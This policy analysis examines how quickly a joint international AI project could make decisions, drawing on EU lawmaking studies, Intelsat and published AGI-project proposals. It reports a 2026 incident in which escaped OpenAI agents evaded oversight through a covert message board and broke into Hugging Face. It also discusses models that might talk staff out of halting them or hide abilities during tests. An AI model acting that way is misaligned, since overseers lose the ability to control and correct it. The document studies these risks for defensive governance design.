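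Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, examined 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019. They found that after 2004, whether the Council needed unanimity or a majority made no difference to how long adoption took. But their sample leaves out proposals that never passed, including any that a single government blocked for good.

A voting rule can affect decisions even when no vote is held, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has reason to compromise beforehand. Counting votes therefore can't show how much the rule matters. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) examines the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal understanding of 1966 that many historians believe gave every government a veto for almost twenty years. National leaders renounced it at a summit in Paris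 in 1974. Golub and Ovádek found that this had no significant effect on later decisions, apparently because the treaty's voting rules had been working all along. If this explanation is right, the founders of a joint AI project should choose its formal voting rule carefully, even if they expect its council to decide almost everything by consensus.

### Whether more members mean slower decisions

Enlargement ought to slow decisions, since each new member brings another set of interests and another delegation to consult. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, found that it did, and attributed the delay to the rising cost of organizing a decision. Other studies have found no effect, or the opposite:

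| Study | Laws | Effect of enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Golub, 1999 | Directives proposed 1974–95 | None from Greece, Spain or Portugal joining |
| Golub, 2007 | Directives, 1968–98 | Faster decisions |
| Hertz and Leuffen, 2011 | All directives, among other laws | Slower decisions |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2022 | Directives adopted 1990–2019 | Slower after 1995, no effect from ten countries joining in 2004 |

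One possible reason for the weak effects is that the EU chooses its members. Golub pointed out in 1999 that a country must accept existing EU law and show that it can apply it before joining, so newcomers may disagree with the others less than their number suggests. The EU also changed its procedures around the same time as several enlargements, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The evidence gives no reliable figure for how much slower a project with 20 members would be than one with ten, but it does suggest that the choice of members matters as well as their number.

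### Average times and urgent laws

In the European Parliament's 2019–24 term, laws agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months, one month less than in the previous term. Laws that needed a second reading took 39 months in both terms, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, and none went to a third. An AI developer that releases a model every two to three months would release six to eight models in 17 months.

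Kaveshnikov and Domanov find that the Treaty of Amsterdam was the only EU treaty reform since 1990 that sped up decisions. A 2007 agreement between the EU institutions did more to speed them up than most of the treaties. It firmly established trilogues, meetings at which negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a text before the formal votes. Golub and Ovádek note that trilogues have arguably made lawmaking less transparent than it would be with open debate.

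The EU can also legislate much faster than its averages. On 13 March 2020 the Commission proposed letting governments use regional development money against COVID-19, and Regulation (EU) 2020/460 was final 17 days later. In 2025 Parliament and the Council took 47 days to postpone companies' sustainability reporting duties in Directive (EU) 2025/794. Parliament used its urgent procedure both times. These laws were quick partly because few governments objected to releasing money the EU already had or to postponing an obligation. They therefore don't show how fast the same procedure would be for a law that divided governments.

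Elections may also affect timing. *Negotiating under political uncertainty* argues that leaders facing unpredictable elections avoid taking clear positions abroad, and that this should matter more when the country is large. France's presidential election is already complicating talks on the EU's next long-term budget. If ten democracies ran a joint project and each held a national election every four years, one of them would hold an election about every five months.

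### Peace operations and ties among diplomats

Outside the EU, researchers have fewer decisions to compare, and most of their work on speed concerns crises. Response speed is hard to measure because an organization can issue a vague statement in a day and then take months to act on it. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* proposes separately timing how long an organization takes to recognize the crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. It also accounts for how precise and binding the measures are. A WHO emergency declaration that governments are free to ignore would therefore not count the same as a binding order issued on the same day.

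Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, interviewed 50 ambassadors at four regional organizations to find out why some organizations take longer than others to set up peace operations. The main factor was the strength of personal relations among decision-makers. Ambassadors who know one another well can find out early what a colleague's government will accept, without putting either government's position on record. The EU was the slowest of the four despite having more money, and Hardt attributes its slowness to its highly formal culture.

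Hardt makes a similar case in the book *Time to React*. Reviewing it in *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*, Snyder (2014) calls the findings useful but asks whether informal dealings reduce transparency and accountability, and whether the UN works the same way.

Four organizations are too few to rule out other explanations. Ranking them by how close their ambassadors are and by how fast they decide would produce the same order by chance one time in 24. The organizations also differ in other ways, including the conflicts they deal with. The cause may also run the other way, since ambassadors probably get on better when their governments agree. The evidence on trilogues covers far more decisions and also favours informal contact, but it concerns organized negotiations, not personal ties.

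In UN peacekeeping, the slowest step often comes after the decision. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) argues that the countries sending troops differ greatly in how quickly they deploy, so a mission's speed depends heavily on who takes part. People tend to blame the UN's bureaucracy when troops arrive late. At the UN's highest level of readiness, governments promise to deploy a unit within 60 days of a request. The UN counts eleven units that have deployed from this level since it set up the system. *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment* (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna, 2021) examines why the UN has made so little headway.

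The same problem could arise when members of a joint AI project have to pay for a cluster. Suppose that ten governments each take two months on average to send their share, with the same chance of paying on any given day. The average time until the last of *n* governments has paid is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) months,

which is 5.9 months for ten. The project would have seven of the ten shares after only 2.2 months. If every government paid twice as fast, the project would still wait 2.9 months for all ten. It would therefore gain more from being able to start with seven shares than from making every member twice as prompt.

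### How far the findings apply to a laboratory

The best-supported finding is that disagreement among members delays decisions, and there is little reason to expect a joint AI laboratory to be different. Schulz and König found that proposals took 73 to 195 per cent longer when they fell outside the EU's core areas, where governments' interests were probably less alike. Founders of a joint AI project could reduce such delays by choosing members with similar aims. They could also settle in the founding agreement how to share contracts and access to the models, though this would lengthen the founding negotiations.

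The measured effects of voting rules are harder to apply to a laboratory's council, because they range from none to almost fivefold within the EU alone and concern laws that bind hundreds of millions of people. The council would mostly approve budgets, purchases and plans. These are more like the EU's regulations and decisions, which often make specific adjustments to existing law, than its directives, which took 80 per cent longer. The European Parliament's effect on EU laws would also have no close equivalent unless national parliaments had to approve the project's funding.

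None of the EU studies measures how much time delegation saves, because they track proposals that the Commission sent to the Council and so leave out matters the Council had already delegated. The case for delegation therefore has to rely on examples such as the European Central Bank's bond purchases in March 2020.

Informal contact may matter more in a small organization than in the EU, where national ambassadors work in the same city all year. Delegates who fly in for two council meetings a year have little chance to learn what the others could accept. Members could station permanent representatives at the laboratory, which would cost little compared with a computing cluster. To limit the loss of transparency, they could publish a record of what the representatives settle among themselves.

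The project could collect better data on its own speed than researchers have had for the EU. For each decision, staff could record when they first saw the need, when the proposal reached the council, when the council approved it and when the last member paid. They should also record the proposals they dropped because they expected an objection. If the data covered only the requests the council received, the council could appear quick because the director had stopped asking for anything difficult.

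## Which decisions a joint AI project would face, sorted by required response time

Only some of a joint AI project's decisions would have to be made quickly, and its founders would have to work out which ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. A council that slow could not stop a thief from copying a model's weights, but it could choose a data centre site in plenty of time.

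### A test for sorting decisions

The first step of the test is to compare the required response time with how long the body normally in charge would take to decide. A mismatch exists only where the required response time is shorter. For example, if a council needs seven months to admit a new member and nobody needs an answer for a year, a faster council would not help the project.

When a decision is needed sooner than member governments can make it, the founders have to ask how easy it is to reverse and how much it affects members' vital interests, such as defence or public services. A director can safely decide how to share out chips after a power failure, because a wrong choice delays work by a few days. Cutting off a member's access to a model is just as easy to reverse, but if that country's hospitals rely on the model, its government will want immediate notice and a quick way to appeal.

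A public release of a model's weights is at the other extreme. Nobody can undo it, and it affects every member. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control such a decision only if they can prevent it. The founders could therefore forbid any release until governments have agreed to it, so that a slow council would delay the release instead of learning about it afterwards.

Some decisions have a slow part and a fast part. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that the first project to build AGI would have to choose a constitution for it, a document setting out the values and aims the AI should follow. The essay's most obvious solution is to give the governing board the final say, including where the constitution is unclear. Governments could spend a year on the text, but unclear cases would come up every day the model was in use, so staff would have to settle most of them and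 refer only the important ones to the board.

### Fifteen decisions and their time limits

The response times in the table below are estimates. The estimate for halting a training run follows *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a project run by the US government. The figure for the working life of chips comes from *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European laboratory by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The estimate for a change of purpose is based on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members took four years to replace their first agreement, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

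| Decision | Required response time (estimate) | Basis of the estimate | Suitable body | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access after a breach | 2 hours | Time needed to copy a large model's weights | Security officer on duty | Report to the director the same day |
| Halt a training run | 1 hour | Proposed deadline for justifying a halt | Any technical employee, through a duty officer | Senior approval for a longer halt |
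| Withdraw a faulty model | 1 to 3 days | Judgement: harm grows with each day of use | Director | Council review at its next meeting |
| Reallocate work after a cluster fails | 2 to 7 days | An idle $3 billion cluster loses about $2 million in value a day | Head of computing | Monthly record of chip use |
| Start a large training run | 2 to 4 weeks | Cost of idle chips; runs last weeks to months | Safety board, within the council's budget | Supermajority and written safety case |
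| Judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold | 1 to 4 weeks | Judgement: further training and release wait for the answer | Panel of outside experts | Written reasons, open to appeal |
| Release a model | 2 to 6 weeks | Developers release models two weeks to three months apart | Committee of members; director for minor updates | Independent tests beforehand |
| Order chips | 1 to 3 months | The same capacity costs about 26% less after a year | Director, up to a limit | Audit; council approval above the limit |
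| Lease computing capacity | 1 to 3 months | Judgement: another buyer may take it | Director, up to a limit | Audit; council approval above the limit |
| Set senior pay | 1 to 2 months | Judgement: candidates have other offers | Pay committee, within an agreed range | Yearly report to members |
| Choose a site | 1 to 2 years | Construction takes 1 to 3.6 years, if planning starts about 5 years ahead | Council | Independent cost review |
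| Secure power | 1 to 2 years | As for the site | Council and host government | Host country's energy regulator |
| Approve the next cluster | 1 to 2 years | Chips last about 4 years and a new cluster may take 2 to build | Council | Votes on money in national parliaments |
| Admit a member | 1 to 2 years | Judgement: in time to help pay for the next cluster | Council, by supermajority | Security inspection |
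| Change the project's purpose | 2 years or more | Intelsat's four-year renegotiation | Member governments | Ratification |

The two-hour limit for responding to a breach assumes a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. A thief could copy them in 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, or in 13 minutes over one ten times as fast.

A council that met every six months, with papers due two weeks ahead, would take 15 weeks on average to reach a new item. That is too slow for the first ten decisions in the table and fast enough for the last five. If it met as often as CERN's council, the average wait would be about seven weeks. It could then handle some chip orders, leases and pay decisions too, but it still couldn't reliably handle any of the first seven decisions.

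Rules on pay can matter as much as who sets salaries. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to offer competitive salaries, and notes that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, voluntarily restricted its hiring conditions. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 after missing its recruitment target.

### Halting a run and restarting it

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee, however junior, halt a training run. The employee would contact a duty officer, and no one else would be needed to carry out the halt. That officer would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour. If reviewers found the threat credible, the project's board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more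 senior approval, which limits what a saboteur could do.

Emergency reporting can become much faster with practice. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, the time a warning took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Restarting would be harder than stopping. The technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The project would need the same approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before employees used the model in their own work, and before the model gained access to more systems. A simple majority could change reporting requirements, since the board could easily change them back.

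The OpenAI incident of 2026 supports stricter rules for restarting. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI deleted the message board its escaped agents were using to communicate, but the agents set up another within days of the tests resuming. The incident also shows that a power to stop is of limited use until someone recognizes the problem. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

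The safety board could decide on a restart in days. If the governing council had to decide instead, and met in mid-June and mid-November, a halt that began on 1 August could last 15 weeks. A $3 billion cluster with no other work would lose about $210 million in value over that time.

### How published proposals divide authority

MacAskill would give America's allies a say in only a few decisions and leave the rest to the United States. Forethought expects this to make the project less bureaucratic. Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

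Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Major decisions would include what values the AI follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. MacAskill's draft treaty also lists choosing the contractor, excluding a willing member and amending the treaty.

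The requirement for six founders would matter most at the start. If only the founding members had votes, the United States would hold 52 of 67 shares, or 78 per cent, and could pass the voting test by itself. But the draft treaty in Forethought includes only the voting test. If governments signed that text unchanged, the United States could make major decisions alone until the other countries' combined votes exceeded half of its own.

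MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, where the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes. But if members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly that share, so European governments could delay a launch but could not block it if those three sided with the United States. Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously.

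A joint AI project could use a voting threshold that falls over time for budgets and chip orders, where a long deadlock is expensive. The same rule would be dangerous for releasing model weights, because members with a serious objection could lose their veto after two months.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the United States to keep even more control. In Belfield's partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult the others. Belfield also considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks they all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted.

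Under this plan, allies could raise objections and ultimately withdraw. Their threat to leave could influence where the next cluster is built, because the project would need their money. The threat would have much less influence in the week of a disputed release, when the allies would already have paid for the chips and the model would already be trained.

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves the founding members to decide whether to license their models, run them centrally for members or publish them, but does not specify who would approve each release. In the Centre for Future Generations' more detailed proposal, a board of national representatives would handle high-stakes strategy, and the laboratory's leaders would manage daily operations. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, one on scaling and deployment and the other on whether the laboratory was keeping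 to its mission.

The Centre for Future Generations would also have the board approve a plan for tightening its own oversight as AI improved. For example, a large release might need additional approval if the model crossed a set level of capability. Members could then give the director wide powers over early models without losing control of dangerous ones. But the plan would slow decisions as events sped up, so members would need to line up the extra reviewers in advance.

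### Whether governments can approve releases

If a joint project finished a new model every eight weeks, a council that met twice a year would usually vote on one the project had already replaced. A standing committee could work faster, with each government appointing a representative and a deputy to follow the tests as they ran and vote within two weeks of the results.

MacAskill's double test might then be workable. Suppose that the United States is always ready to approve a safe model on time, and that each of the other eight founders is ready 80 per cent of the time. The project needs five of those eight, and would get them on time for 94 per cent of releases. In a year with six releases, the chance that at least one would be late for lack of votes is 29 per cent. This calculation assumes that governments are late independently, but a dispute that divided the members could delay every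 release for months.

The committee could review only models that might pose new dangers and let the director release minor updates. Members would have to define a minor update by what the model can do, because reinforcement learning alone can make a model much more capable. Outside testers could check whether an updated model had gained dangerous abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, and send it to the committee if it had.

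A vote on public release would also miss some of the risk. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in 2026 because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. An organization can still use an unreleased model internally, and someone could steal it. Hastings-Woodhouse's vote before internal use would cover that stage. In a joint project, the expert safety board could cast this vote within weeks, and governments could reserve the right to be told first about models above a set threshold.

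### A project's plans for 24 months

Suppose a joint project has been running a $3 billion cluster since 2028. Its council meets in mid-June and mid-November, with papers due two weeks ahead. The United States pays $1 billion a year, which Congress has to approve annually. The EU has set aside $7 billion for 2028 to 2034, or $1 billion a year, and the other members together pay $500 million a year.

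On 1 January 2029 the staff conclude that the project needs a second cluster within two years. It would cost $5 billion, of which the United States and the EU would each pay $2 billion. Building it takes 14 months, so the director has to sign the order by 1 November 2029. The project also plans two generations of models. Each needs four months of training, starting on 1 April, and six weeks of testing.

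| Decision | Date needed | Date if the council decides and members then find the money | Delay | Repair | Date after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the first run | 1 April 2029 | Mid-June 2029 | 11 weeks | Delegate to the safety board | 1 April 2029 |
| Release the first model | Mid-September 2029 | Mid-June 2030 | 9 months | Delegate to the members' committee | Late September 2029 |
| Order the second cluster | 1 November 2029 | 23 January 2031 | Almost 15 months | Authorize the order and money in advance | 1 October 2029 |
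| Start the second run | 1 April 2030 | Mid-June 2030 | 11 weeks | Delegate to the safety board | 1 April 2030 |
| Release the second model | Mid-September 2030 | Mid-June 2031 | 9 months | Delegate to the members' committee | Late September 2030 |
| Choose a site for a third cluster | End of 2030 | Mid-November 2030 | None | None | Mid-November 2030 |

The first run starts late because its safety case is ready in March and the council next meets in June. Training ends in mid-October and testing in late November, just after the council has met again, so the finished model waits almost seven months for approval. The same thing happens to its successor. In 24 months the project releases one model instead of two. The first model is nine months late, and in that time a company that released a model every two to three months would have released three or four.

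The second cluster does even worse. The council discusses it in June 2029 and approves it in November, after the fiscal 2030 budget year has begun, so the American agency asks for its $2 billion in the fiscal 2031 budget. If Congress passes that appropriation as late in the year as it passed the Energy Department's for fiscal 2026, the money arrives on 23 January 2031, three weeks after the cluster was due to open, and the cluster opens in March 2032. If the cost of a leading cluster keeps growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, $5 billion will by then buy less than half the share of one that it would have bought on the planned date.

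The five months between the council's meetings can delay US funding by a year. If the council had approved the cluster in June 2029, the President could have asked Congress to add the money to the fiscal 2030 bills. The order might then have gone out between October 2029 and January 2030.

The EU's fixed contribution is dependable, but it does not cover a second cluster. Under the draft budget rules, the EU could raise the programme's total by up to 20 per cent, or $1.4 billion, if its spending ceilings left room. It would have to draw the other $600 million from a reserve or revise the seven-year budget. The last revision took seven to eight months, so in this example the EU would still be ready before the United States.

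Delegation puts both training runs back on schedule and brings each release within about two weeks of its planned date. The council could instead hold extraordinary sessions, but it would need four in two years for these planned decisions alone.

Giving the director authority to order the cluster would achieve little without the money, so governments would have to commit it before the need arose. When they founded the project, they could authorize a second cluster costing up to $5 billion. Congress could pass an advance appropriation of $2 billion for fiscal 2030, and the EU could include its $2 billion in the 2028–2034 budget from the start. If the other members also set aside the last $1 billion, the director could sign on 1 October 2029, a month early. If Congress later cancelled its appropriation, the remaining $3 billion would still buy three fifths of the cluster.

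Members might hesitate to approve so much money years ahead. They could approve it on the condition that the first cluster is fully used and the project has followed its safety rules, and let a majority of the council cancel the order before the director signs it. The director could choose the chips shortly before ordering. Belfield suggests that governments instead promise early to buy the next generation of chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one and public bodies buy more slowly.

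### When delay is a benefit

The repairs are meant to keep the project on schedule, but delaying a dangerous release can prevent great harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

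How long a release should wait depends on what people do in the meantime. Let *q* be the probability that a finished model has a dangerous flaw, *S* the damage if the project releases it with that flaw, and *c* the cost of each week of delay. If there is a flaw, suppose that testers find it at a constant rate *h* per week. The expected net benefit of waiting *t* weeks is

*qS*(1 − e^(−*ht*)) − *ct*.

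If *qSh* is greater than *c*, the benefit is largest at

*t* = (1/*h*) × ln(*qSh*/*c*).

Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause $20 billion of damage, each week of delay costs $50 million, and testers would find half of such flaws within four weeks. The best delay is then about seven weeks. If the flaw would cause $200 billion of damage, the best delay is about 20 weeks.

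If nobody is testing, *h* is zero and waiting achieves nothing in this model. In the 24-month example, the first AI system is held for the council for almost seven months after its tests end. That delay would help only if testers kept working or others used the time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the system could attack.

The formula also assumes that testers will eventually find any flaw. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognize a test and hide its abilities or aims, and that complete safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, so pauses will probably be necessary. No fixed testing period would be long enough for such a model, and the project would have to wait for better methods.

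Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Developers would also say in advance which checks they must complete before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that a review's length doesn't determine its quality, so the rule should depend on finishing the agreed checks. A project that followed it would release some models quickly and hold others for months, regardless of the council's calendar.

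Slow procedures protect the public only when nothing happens until the council acts. This is the case when the council is deciding whether to release a model, but not when a faulty model is already in use.

### When others go around a slow project

A project that holds back a model cannot stop other developers from releasing theirs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, and would limit how many parties are needed to change the agreement so that it could respond quickly. One critic told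 Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the project is ahead of its competitors. A coalition of bridge powers might finish a model no more capable than several already on sale. Holding it back would protect the public from flaws peculiar to that model, but not from abilities the other models already have. MacAskill's coalition would be ahead of everyone else, so delaying a release could prevent harm for as long as its lead lasted.

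Members and staff could also bypass the council. A government that urgently wanted a model for its armed forces could buy one from a private company. A director might describe a major release as an update, or split a large chip order into several that each fell below the spending limit. A limit on total yearly orders would close the order-splitting loophole, and outside tests of capability would make it harder to pass off a major release as an update.

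Developers can also use the fear of being bypassed as an excuse for never waiting, since each can point to a rival. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that companies should not do so alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, separates the question of whether to slow down now from the need to prepare the means of doing so.

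Before each training run, members of a joint project could agree on which checks the model must pass, who can extend testing, and for how long. Under MacAskill's rule, any four of the nine founding members could hold back a release indefinitely. If they had to renew their objection each month and give reasons that the safety board could examine, it would be harder for them to use safety as a bargaining tool in a contract dispute.
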